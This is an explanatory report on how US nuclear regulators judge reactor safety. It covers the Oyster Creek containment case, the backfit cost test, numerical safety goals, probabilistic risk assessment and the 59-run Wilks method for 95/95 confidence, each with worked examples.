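| Most that corrosion could remove in a year | 0.0035 |
| Most that corrosion could remove between measurements | 0.014 |

Corrosion could use up only about a fifth of the margin before AmerGen measured again. Even if the steel corroded four times as fast as the board's upper limit, it would still be thick enough at the next measurement.

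The groups argued that the board had applied the wrong standard when it accepted, on a preponderance of the evidence, that the shell met the thickness limits. Read literally, that standard requires only a 51% chance that the shell is thick enough, which few people would find reassuring. The groups wanted a preponderance of the evidence to show reasonable assurance, which they took to mean 95% confidence, that the shell complied.

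The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2009) rejected this argument. The Commission held that reasonable assurance depends on technical judgement and compliance with the rules, and does not equal 95% confidence or any other percentage. AmerGen had to show compliance only by a preponderance of the evidence. Witnesses for the company and the staff had testified that no rule, engineering code or industry practice required 95% intervals for such measurements.

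If a preponderance of the evidence is enough, most of the remaining assurance comes from safety margins inside the rules. The engineering code required the shell to withstand twice the stress of an unlikely combination of events, in which an earthquake strikes while the space above the shell is full of water and the pressure inside is below normal. A shell that narrowly failed this requirement would probably still survive those events. The Commission can accept a modest standard of proof for compliance because the limit is strict.

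That works only if the possible errors are smaller than the margin. Anthony Baratta, one of the three judges on the licensing board, agreed with the result but was uneasy that large areas of the shell had no recent measurements and some had none at all. "We do not know what the actual safety factor is," he wrote, although he thought it was probably above two. Sandia National Laboratories had calculated 2.15, but from the same limited measurements. Baratta wanted AmerGen to estimate the thickness between the measured points as part of a computer analysis it had already promised. The Commission ordered its staff to review that analysis more closely, while the board's majority maintained that the licence did not depend on it.

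New evidence arrived before the Commission ruled. During a refuelling shutdown in late 2008, inspectors found a blister in the epoxy with a six-inch rust stain below it. The same stain was visible in a 2006 video, which the operator had not made as part of its inspection. A temporary coating meant to keep water out had also come loose, and water had entered four of the ten sections around the shell. This evidence counted against the board's finding of "no reasonable likelihood" of further corrosion. But the steel at the blister had lost only 0.0034 inch, which supported the board's fallback argument that any corrosion would be too slow to matter.

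The groups asked the Commission to reopen the record and admit the staff's inspection report. The majority refused because the groups had not shown that the report raised a significant safety issue or would have changed the result. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented in part and would have admitted the report. The Third Circuit asked the parties whether the March 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan affected the case, and it upheld the renewal that May.

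### Can anyone check the finding?

Supporters of the verbal standard say that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs room to judge each plant on its facts. An earlier D.C. Circuit decision, which the Commission cited at Oyster Creek, contrasts such expert judgement with "a mechanical verbal formula". The siting rules in the North Anna case gave a more practical reason, that nobody yet had enough experience to write detailed numerical standards for sites.

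Oyster Creek shows how a confidence level could mislead. Inspectors chose measuring points on the outside of the shell where the steel looked thin, then ground the surface flat, which removed another 0.1 to 0.2 inch. The inside measurements came from small grids that left most of the shell uncovered. A statistician could have calculated a 95% interval from either set, but it would not have given 95% confidence about the whole shell, because neither set was a representative sample. According to Baratta's statement, engineers had used a 95% interval years earlier to project how thin the steel would become, and arrived at 0.736 inch. The 95% level was useful there because the engineers were answering a narrow question about particular data.

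The review can be thorough even without a numerical standard. Eric Leeds, the Commission's director of reactor regulation, said the Oyster Creek review was the most extensive licence renewal review up to then and the first to include an adjudicatory hearing (World Nuclear News, *Oyster Creek licence renewed to 2029*). He hoped it would give the people of New Jersey more confidence in the plant.

Critics object that residents cannot tell from a finding of reasonable assurance how confident the Commission is. The Commission has used the phrase for a provisional finding about a reactor whose design was unfinished, a geological finding that a court thought proven beyond reasonable doubt, and a finding about a steel shell that nobody had fully measured. It was probably not equally confident in all three.

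It is also hard to say what would refute such a finding. In August 2011 an earthquake about 11 miles from North Anna shook the plant harder at some frequencies than its designers had assumed. Both reactors shut down safely. If the Commission had claimed in the 1970s that such shaking would occur less than once in 10,000 years, the earthquake would have been strong evidence against the claim. The Commission had instead found reasonable assurance of safety, so a critic could argue that the earthquake refuted the finding, and the Commission could cite the safe shutdown as confirmation.

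The critics are right about the final judgement, but an opponent can check some of the findings beneath it, such as whether a steel wall is 0.736 inch thick or whether a fault has moved in 35,000 years. The Commission did not have to say how sure it was, so nobody outside it can check how it allowed for the steel that AmerGen never measured. It could estimate its confidence and give its reasons without making any percentage binding. The standard also relies heavily on the Commission's technical rules. A law that applied "reasonable assurance" to frontier AI without comparable rules would leave nearly the whole decision to unexplained judgement.

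### Recent reforms

Two recent reforms left section 182a's requirement of adequate protection in place. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the Commission to revise its mission statement so that licensing is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit the use or benefits of nuclear energy. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, called for final decisions on new reactor applications within 18 months. It also ordered the Commission to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by November 2026.

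An executive order cannot amend a statute, but the Commission's rules supply most of what the statute's words mean. If the Commission relaxes a technical limit, a plant can comply with less margin and still receive the same finding of reasonable assurance. A deadline could also reduce the evidence behind a finding without changing its wording, because staff who must decide within 18 months may settle for fewer tests.

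## When may a nuclear regulator weigh safety against cost?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sometimes wants the owner of a licensed reactor to change it, for example by adding a safety device. The Commission calls such a change a backfit. If the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection, the Commission may not consider the cost, and the owner must make the change. If the plant already provides adequate protection, the Commission may order the change only if it would make the plant substantially safer and the improvement justifies the cost.

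US nuclear law requires adequate protection regardless of cost. Regulators may weigh safety against cost only for measures that go beyond that minimum. Kaplow's formula for setting a standard of proof has no such minimum, so a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk.

### The case that separated the two

The Commission adopted its first backfit rule in 1970. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the agency consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The head of the agency's own reform task force complained that the agency's staff had ordered changes that cost consumers billions of dollars and, in some cases, might have made plants less safe. In 1985 the Commission added a cost test to the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never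 allowed the Commission to consider cost when ordering a backfit.

The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) rejected that argument but struck down the rule. The judges found two separate powers in the Act. Section 182(a) requires adequate protection and does not mention cost. Section 161 lets the Commission impose further requirements to "minimize danger to life or property". Using this second power is optional, so the Commission may consider cost when deciding whether to use it.

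Judge Abner Mikva gave several reasons for keeping cost out of section 182(a). Congress had told agencies to compare costs with benefits in other laws, including a 1936 flood control act, so it knew how to require the comparison. In 1974 a senator asked the director of reactor regulation whether cost ever prevented the use of the newest safety devices. The director replied that the safety decision came first and added, "If it costs additional money, it costs additional money." The regulators had also written in a 1973 decision that a plant is "no safer because it is needed".

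The 1985 rule followed this principle only in part. It exempted changes that a plant needed to avoid "undue risk", the Commission's other name for falling short of adequate protection, so a company could not have used cost as an excuse for ignoring an existing standard. But the Commission had said, both when it published the rule and in its brief to the court, that it would consider cost before adopting a stricter view of what counted as undue risk. The cost to the industry could therefore have prevented the Commission from raising the standard. The court held that the Commission must ignore cost both when it decides what adequate protection requires and when it enforces that decision.

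Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the Commission had to clarify its rule, but he thought the majority had gone too far. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which a very expensive safety measure would save some lives, but losing nuclear power would kill more people through economic collapse. A complete ban on considering cost could then turn the Act into a "suicide pact". He thought this unlikely, and Congress could amend the Act if it happened.

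Williams also explained why cost has to count above the floor. Suppose a new safety device is cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the Commission could never consider cost, it would have to require the device in every reactor, which might force old plants to close, or in none, which would leave new plants less safe than they could easily be.

The Commission did not appeal, and in 1988 it issued a revised rule that barred it from considering cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, demanding "objective criteria" for telling necessary measures from extra ones. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule as written in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989) but left the group free to challenge how the Commission applied it.

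### How the backfit rule works

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, in its July 2026 text, takes the Commission and its staff through four steps:

1. They decide whether the change is a backfit. It is one if a new rule, or a new staff interpretation of an old rule, would make the owner alter the plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation after a cut-off date, such as the date of its operating licence.
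2. They check for an exception. The cost test does not apply if the plant needs the change to comply with its licence, the Commission's rules or the owner's written promises. It also does not apply if the plant needs the change for adequate protection, or if the Commission is defining or redefining what counts as adequate.
3. If no exception applies, they analyse whether the change would substantially increase overall protection. A change that brings only a small gain fails here even if it is nearly free.
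4. They decide whether the gain justifies the direct and indirect costs. The rule lists nine factors to consider, including the risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of shutting the plant down and the possibility that extra complexity will make it less safe.

The Commission must always order a change that is needed for adequate protection, whatever it costs. If two designs would both provide that protection, the owner may normally pick the cheaper one, and the Commission may consider cost if it has to choose the design itself.

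Questions about adequate protection arise less often than one might expect from the lawsuits. The Commission noted in the Federal Register (1988) that most backfits at individual plants in the first year of the 1985 rule simply brought those plants into compliance.

Once a plant has a licence, the burden of proof moves from the company to the Commission, which has to justify any change. The backfit rule does not specify a standard of proof for showing that a change would bring the expected gain.

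The Commission may soon find it harder to order changes while a plant is under construction. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would stop the Commission from changing a certified design merely to make plants more standardised. The Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

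### A cost-benefit example

The Commission compares radiation with money by putting a dollar value on each person-rem that a measure would avoid. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person. The collective dose is 1,000 person-rem whether 1,000 people receive 1 rem each or 10,000 people receive 0.1 rem each.

The Commission's 2022 guidance values a person-rem at $5,200, in 2014 prices. The Commission got this figure by multiplying $9 million, the value it places on preventing one death, by a risk of about 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. The previous value, from 1995, was $2,000.

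Suppose a new device would cost $10 million to install at a plant with 20 years left to run. It would cut the chance of a severe accident from 5 in 100,000 per year to 2 in 100,000, and such an accident would give the public a collective dose of 2 million person-rem. The expected dose avoided is

0.00003 × 2,000,000 × 20 = 1,200 person-rem.

At $5,200 each, these are worth $6.24 million, so the device fails the cost test. But an accident would also ruin land and buildings. If that damage came to $10 billion, the device would avoid another 0.00003 × $10 billion × 20 = $6 million in expected losses, and it would pass.

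| Benefits counted | At $2,000 per person-rem | At $5,200 per person-rem |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose avoided | $2.4 million | $6.24 million |
| Radiation dose and property damage avoided | $8.4 million | $12.24 million |

The device passes in only one of the four cases, although its effect on safety is the same in all of them. In its first lawsuit, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the 1985 rule left out the money saved by preventing an accident, but the D.C. Circuit threw out the rule without ruling on that complaint.

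The result also depends on evidence about very rare accidents. If the device cut the yearly risk by 2 in 100,000 instead of 3, the largest benefit in the table would fall to $8.16 million and the device would fail the cost-benefit test. Few engineers could be sure which of the two figures was right. A real analysis would also discount future benefits, which would make the device harder to justify.

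### What the Commission ordered after Fukushima

In its comments on the 1988 rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists said cost was blocking improvements to the Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material at many older American reactors. Experts were very unsure how it would perform if the reactor core was damaged. The Commission replied in the Federal Register that its staff could consider cost because, on the information they had, they did not think the overall risk was undue.

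In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors with Mark I containments melted. A year later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants with Mark I containments, or the similar Mark II, to have reliable vents for releasing pressure. It judged the vents necessary for adequate protection, so they did not have to pass a cost test.

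The Commission issued two other orders on the same day. One required every plant to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment for a long loss of power, also as necessary for adequate protection. The other required better gauges for the water level in the pools that hold used fuel. The Commission justified the gauges as a significant safety improvement rather than as necessary for adequate protection. It exempted that order from the backfit rule, which avoided the cost test without expanding what adequate protection requires.

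The commissioners did not order filters for the vents, although a filter would trap much of the radioactive material in the gas that a vent released during a meltdown. In 2012 the Commission's staff calculated that the benefits they could express in dollars were smaller than the filters' cost, but they recommended filters anyway because of benefits they could not price. In 2013 the commissioners instead required vents that would work during a meltdown, and in 2015 they ended work on a rule that might have required filtering.

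So cost was irrelevant to the original vents and counted heavily against the filters, although both would be part of the same system. There was an engineering reason to treat them differently, since the vents were meant to help prevent a meltdown and a filter would matter only after one had begun. But the backfit rule doesn't make that distinction, so the commissioners had to use their own judgement.

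In 2019 the Commission approved a rule that made the requirement for portable equipment permanent. The commissioners had already dropped a proposed duty to maintain guidelines for managing a meltdown, because it did not meet the backfit test, and relied on the industry to keep the guidelines voluntarily. By three votes to two, they also removed draft provisions that would have required all plants to protect the portable equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes, and left those hazards to decisions about individual plants.

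### Does cost affect the floor anyway?

Critics of the two-part system can argue that it only hides the role of cost. Officials must decide which risks adequate protection allows, and they usually have some idea what removing each one would cost. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, said that the Commission's regulations already reflected its view of acceptable cost. Since the Commission presumes that a plant complying with those regulations is adequately safe, any such view would help determine what counts as adequate protection.

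In 1988, the Commission had not defined the level of safety it would require regardless of cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists feared that it would set this level so low that every improvement would face a cost test, and the power companies feared that it would set it so high that none would. The Commission answered that a definition in words would be too vague to prevent abuse and that risk calculations were not yet good enough to support a numerical one. It promised instead to do much as judges do and build up a body of reasoned decisions.

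The main reply to the critics is that a ban on considering cost still limits what the Commission can do. Its staff must record their reasons for using an exception, and a court can overturn a decision about adequate protection that openly relies on cost. Once the Commission has decided that a measure is necessary, an owner cannot avoid it by arguing that they can't afford it.

This reply is convincing about enforcement but weaker about where the floor is set, because an official who quietly rejects a stricter standard as too expensive may leave no evidence for a court to find. The Mark I history is consistent with either account. Fukushima gave the Commission new information about what could go wrong, which is a legitimate reason to change its mind, but the expense may also have made the Commission slower to see the risk as undue.

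### The British alternative

British law makes cost part of the safety duty, because employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer could leave a risk in place only by showing that the money, time and trouble needed to remove it were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The device in the example above costs about 1.6 times its benefit, counting only the radiation dose. It fails the American test, but a British owner would probably have to install it, since 1.6 times is hardly a gross disproportion. The British owner also carries the burden of proof, whereas in the United States the regulator has to justify a backfit. US radiation rules contain a similar phrase, "as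 low as is reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the Commission proposed deleting it while leaving the exposure limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

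## What do numerical safety goals add to the nuclear licensing standard?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a Safety Goal Policy Statement in 1986, two years before it refused to define adequate protection with a number. The statement included numerical limits on how much risk a reactor should add for people living nearby. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the goals to recommendations by the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident.

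The statement begins with two qualitative goals. The first, as a later NRC paper describes it, is to protect individuals well enough that they bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk of generating electricity in other practical ways, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The word "significant" is vague, so the NRC added two numerical health objectives. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile of the plant should be at most 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. The risk that the plant gives people within ten miles a fatal cancer should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. Neither objective quantifies the comparison with other ways of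 generating electricity.

### From death rates to reactor accidents

The NRC put an American's yearly risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 and of fatal cancer at about 2 in 1,000. Multiplying each by 0.001 gives yearly limits of 5 in 10 million and 2 in 1 million.

Checking a plant against these limits means modelling the wind, the local population and how quickly people would leave. The NRC therefore uses two working figures that depend mainly on the plant itself. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000. NRC staff tested these figures by multiplying each by a pessimistic estimate of the chance that such an accident would kill a particular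 neighbour:

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit from the health objective | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Working figure for the accident | 1 in 100,000 (large early release) | 1 in 10,000 (core damage) |
| Chance that the accident kills a given neighbour | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Resulting yearly risk | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

Both results are below the limits, but the estimates in the third row come from studies of light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water. "Core damage" has no obvious meaning for a reactor designed to run on molten fuel.

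The objectives also leave out some of the harm an accident can do. A 1998 NRC staff paper cited Chernobyl as evidence that environmental contamination can be a major consequence of an accident. At Fukushima, radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and an objective based only on deaths leaves out most of that harm.

### How engineers calculate an accident rate

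Core damage is too rare for anyone to measure its frequency at a single plant, so engineers calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, then draw an event tree for each one, with branches wherever a safety system or the crew might succeed or fail.

A hypothetical plant loses grid power once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. The tree has three branch points. The emergency generators fail with probability 0.002. If they do, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for some hours, but it fails with probability 0.05. If the pump works, the crew must restore power before its control batteries run out, and they are too late with probability 0.1.

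| Path | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.04 × 0.998 | 0.0399 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump works, crew restores power | 0.04 × 0.002 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.0000684 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump works, crew is too late | 0.04 × 0.002 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 0.0000076 | Core damage |
| Generators and pump fail | 0.04 × 0.002 × 0.05 | 0.0000040 | Core damage |

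The last two paths add up to 1.16 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years. A real assessment adds thousands of other paths that start with burst pipes, fires or earthquakes. Later stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

Engineers estimate each branch probability with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose maintenance records show that each of the plant's two generators fails to start 3% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. But contaminated fuel could stop both at once, and if such shared causes have a probability of 0.0011, the total is 0.002. Although engineers have plenty of data on single generators, they have very little on the shared causes that contribute more than half of this total.

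Engineers show their uncertainty by giving each input a range of values. A computer picks a value from every range, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the results follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a median of 2 in 100,000 per year and 5% of results above 20 in 100,000. The average is then about 5 in 100,000. The NRC normally compares the average with its goals, so this plant meets the 1-in-10,000 figure. But the true frequency still has about a one-in-eight chance of being higher than that figure, so a regulator who required 95% confidence would reject the plant.

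### A stopping point above the legal floor

Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act still sets the standard for licensing a reactor. Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, wrote that the policy statement "was not a regulation". In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to treat the goals as a definition of "how safe is safe enough". Adequate protection is the minimum, and the goals mark roughly where the NRC can stop asking for improvements. Between the two, the cost test applies. The NRC screens proposed backfits using figures derived from the goals, so that its staff don't spend months analysing a change that would barely affect the risk.

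A plant can miss the numerical safety goals and keep its licence. In the 1990s several owners reported core damage frequencies above 1 in 10,000 per year, and their plants went on running. Meeting the goals doesn't guarantee a licence either, because a plant can be refused one for other reasons, such as an inadequate security plan. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) favours wider use of such figures but accepts that they cannot provide reasonable assurance by themselves.

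The commissioners have been wary of adding more numbers. When they approved work on a revised statement in 1998, they warned their staff against including "too many quantitative guidelines", according to a 1999 NRC paper.

### Weighing a change in risk

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed. It wanted the assessments to complement its traditional engineering rules, and it expected them to reveal rules that were stricter than necessary as well as gaps. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, applies the policy to owners who want to change something in their licence. An owner may use the guide voluntarily. For core damage, its limits work like this:

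| Increase per reactor-year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The NRC considers the request, normally without needing the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC normally does not consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter.

Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to keep one generator out of service for repairs 14 days a year instead of 3. While it is out, the chance of losing backup power rises from 0.002 to about 0.031, and the core damage rate from the event tree rises from 1.16 to about 18 in 100,000 per year. The 11 extra days add about 5 in 1,000,000 to the plant's yearly core damage rate. That increase falls in the middle row, so the NRC would consider the request if the plant's total risk was low enough.

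The number alone would not be enough for approval. The owner must also show that the plant will still comply with the rules (or request an exemption) and that it will keep enough safety margin and its defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The owner must then monitor the effects of the change. A reviewer who accepted the calculation could still object that the plant would depend on a single generator for two weeks, and might ask the owner to bring in a portable one.

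A yearly average also hides the danger during those two weeks, when the plant's risk from this cause is more than 15 times its usual level. In 1998, the NRC staff raised the same problem about reactors that are shut down with little water above the core, and suggested a separate goal for such temporary conditions. Other NRC guidance does limit how much risk a single equipment outage may add.

### Should the number be binding?

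A binding limit would let the NRC treat different designs consistently. Requiring a steel wall 0.736 inch thick makes sense for Oyster Creek's containment but not for a reactor without such a wall, whereas the NRC could require both plants to keep severe accidents below the same frequency. A published number would also show outsiders how much risk the NRC accepts, and experience could contradict that number in a way that it can't contradict a finding of reasonable assurance.

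The main objection is that an assessment leaves out whatever its engineers failed to think of. If they overlooked a flood that would disable the generators and the pump together once in 10,000 years, the invented plant's true core damage rate would be nearly ten times the calculated one, and above the goal. Something like this happened at Fukushima, where the tsunami left only one of the plant's emergency generators able to supply power. The Union of Concerned Scientists similarly calls American assessments "overly optimistic" because they consider only damage to the reactor core and ignore the used fuel in storage pools. It also complains that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations, but this complaint is weaker when an owner wants to change a licence, because the NRC has guidance for judging whether the supporting assessment is good enough.

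Accident experience gives some support to the sceptics. In 1975 a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review panel reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, so if the 1975 figure was right, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%. But even if that figure was too low, the study's method had found a real weakness. It identified small leaks combined with operator error as a major danger, and that is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island.

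The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted the cores of five power reactors in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide up to 2011. That is one core per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800, and both rates are well above the American goal of one per 10,000 reactor-years. But both rates average over very different designs, and many of the reactors counted never had to meet that goal.

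The American record is too short to show whether the country's reactors meet the goal. Over about 4,500 reactor-years, a fleet exactly at the goal would have a 36% chance of at least one core-damage accident, so Three Mile Island alone does not show that American reactors fall short. The conclusion depends on whether the partial melt at Lagoona Beach, in an experimental breeder reactor from the 1960s, also counts. If it does, there have been two accidents, and the chance of at least two is under 8%.

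This evidence supports using a numerical goal as one requirement among several. Engineers can compare two generator repair schedules fairly well, because many of the errors in the model affect both. Estimates of a new design's total accident frequency are much less certain, and a licence based on that number alone would be sound only if the engineers had missed nothing important.

### What became binding in 2026

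The NRC came close to adopting binding numerical limits when it wrote Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any type. Early staff drafts included the two health objectives as limits in the rule, but in 2024 the commissioners had the staff replace them with a more flexible requirement. The final rule, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as optional, so applicants can still use the older Parts 50 and 52.

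The final wording, in eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires an applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety". It contains no number. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants propose both the metrics and the objectives, and risk assessment, which mostly plays a supporting role under the older rules, becomes central to decisions such as which equipment counts as safety-related.

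Under Part 53, every applicant needs a numerical case, but two applicants could propose different limits and the NRC could accept both. This approach gives up much of the consistency a binding number would provide. It also relies heavily on experienced reviewers. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May 2026 that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

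Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". In response, the NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would define which events a plant's main safety systems must handle and which rarer events can receive lighter treatment. But the thresholds separating the two groups are in a draft guide, and NRC guides normally describe an acceptable way to comply without making it compulsory.

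The same proposal would give numbers a more direct role after licensing. Owners may already make some changes without asking the NRC if the changes cause no "more than minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. The proposal would let owners show this with quantitative risk results, so their own calculations could help determine whether the NRC reviews a change beforehand.

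By the order's November 2026 deadline, the NRC had issued several final rules:

- In October it let applicants reuse evidence from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense had authorised. FedScoop quotes the agency as saying that this does not alter "any underlying regulatory requirements".
- On 3 November it published stricter deadlines for licensing hearings, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* calls the most significant change to its procedures since 2004.
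- On 17 November it narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to issues that are "novel or noteworthy", according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. That rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

None of these rules limits how often a reactor may have an accident. News coverage up to late November reported no final version of the July proposal, so the working figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 remained guidance.

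## What does a 95/95 confidence criterion show, and what can testing not show?

The NRC has no binding limit on how often a reactor may have an accident, but it enforces binding limits, dating from 1974, on what may happen to the fuel during a loss-of-coolant accident. In such an accident, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses water faster than its normal supply can replace it, so an emergency system has to pump in enough water to stop the fuel overheating. The uranium fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which makes the metal brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat.

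The rule, 10 CFR 50.46, appears in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. It puts three numerical limits on the calculated result of such an accident:

- The cladding must get no hotter than 2,200°F.
- Oxidation must nowhere consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness.
- The reaction must produce no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

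The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the fuel produces heat. A company has to consider pipe breaks of many sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. No one will test this by breaking that pipe in a working reactor, so the evidence is mostly a computer calculation, and the NRC has to decide how convincing the calculation must be.

### Two ways to calculate the temperature

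The original method, in Appendix K to the NRC's rules, used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For instance, engineers had to assume that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* (1977) explains that the method was meant to give an upper bound on the temperature and could not show what would actually happen. Nobody had yet measured how much safety margin the assumptions added.

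Years of experiments then showed that the real temperatures would be much lower. The NRC said Appendix K had restricted how some plants could operate and had diverted effort into analyses based on "assumptions known to be nonphysical". In 1988 the NRC began to accept realistic calculations as an alternative. A company that uses a realistic calculation must estimate its uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the accident would stay within the limits. Engineers call this best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis.

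Regulatory Guide 1.157, the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), accepts 95% as a high probability. The main reason it gives is that the NRC had already accepted 95% for other calculations of heat and water flow. It does not, as Kaplow would, weigh the harm from a wrong approval against the harm from a wrong refusal.

The guide also does not require a separate 95% confidence level. If engineers can justify a bell curve for the temperature, they may add two standard deviations to the average. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and the extra margin allows for doubt about the curve itself. Requiring a separate confidence level became common later. *Rank statistics and bootstrap* (Joucla and Probst, 2006) describes the test for a large break as whether the 95th percentile, "estimated with a high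 degree of confidence", stays within the limits.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Engineers are unsure about many inputs to the calculation, such as how well heat passes from the fuel to the cladding. For each run of the program, they draw a random value for every uncertain input, and the program calculates a peak temperature. They want a figure at least as high as the true 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would not exceed.

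The American statistician Samuel Wilks found a simple way to get one in the 1940s. Each run has a 0.95 chance of landing below the true 95th percentile. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them land below it with probability 0.95^*n*. That is the only way in which the hottest run can be too low, so the hottest run is high enough with probability

1 − 0.95^*n*.

The chance that at least one run falls in the hottest 5% of possible results is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. An engineer can therefore report the highest temperature from 59 runs as a 95/95 value. The arithmetic is the same as in a zero-failure test for a 5% failure rate. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the temperature distribution. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and its fit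 with existing regulation.

Suppose the possible temperatures at a plant follow a bell curve with an average of 1,700°F and a standard deviation of 200°F. The true 95th percentile is 2,029°F, but the engineers don't know that. The hottest of their 59 runs reaches 2,140°F, so they report that figure, and the plant passes because it is 60°F below the 2,200°F limit.

They were a little lucky. Only 0.6% of possible runs exceed 2,200°F, but there is a 31% chance that at least one of 59 will, and then this perfectly good plant would fail. Engineers can reduce that chance by making more runs and reporting the second- or third-hottest. The second-hottest run is too low if at most one run lands above the 95th percentile, which has probability

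0.95^*n* + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n* − 1).

This first drops below 5% at 93 runs, and the equivalent figure for the third-hottest run is 124. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) calculated how far each method overshoots the true 95th percentile of a bell curve. Applied to the invented plant, their results give the third column below:

| Runs | Run reported | Average reported value | Chance that it exceeds 2,200°F |
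|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Hottest | 2,163°F | 31% |
| 93 | Second-hottest | 2,123°F | 11% |
| 124 | Third-hottest | 2,107°F | 4% |

All three methods give at least 95% confidence, and the extra runs mainly protect the company from an unluckily high estimate. Even with those runs, the estimate can be far above the true 95th percentile. In *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method*, a study of a Korean reactor design, even the third-hottest value was nearly 100 kelvins (180°F) above it.

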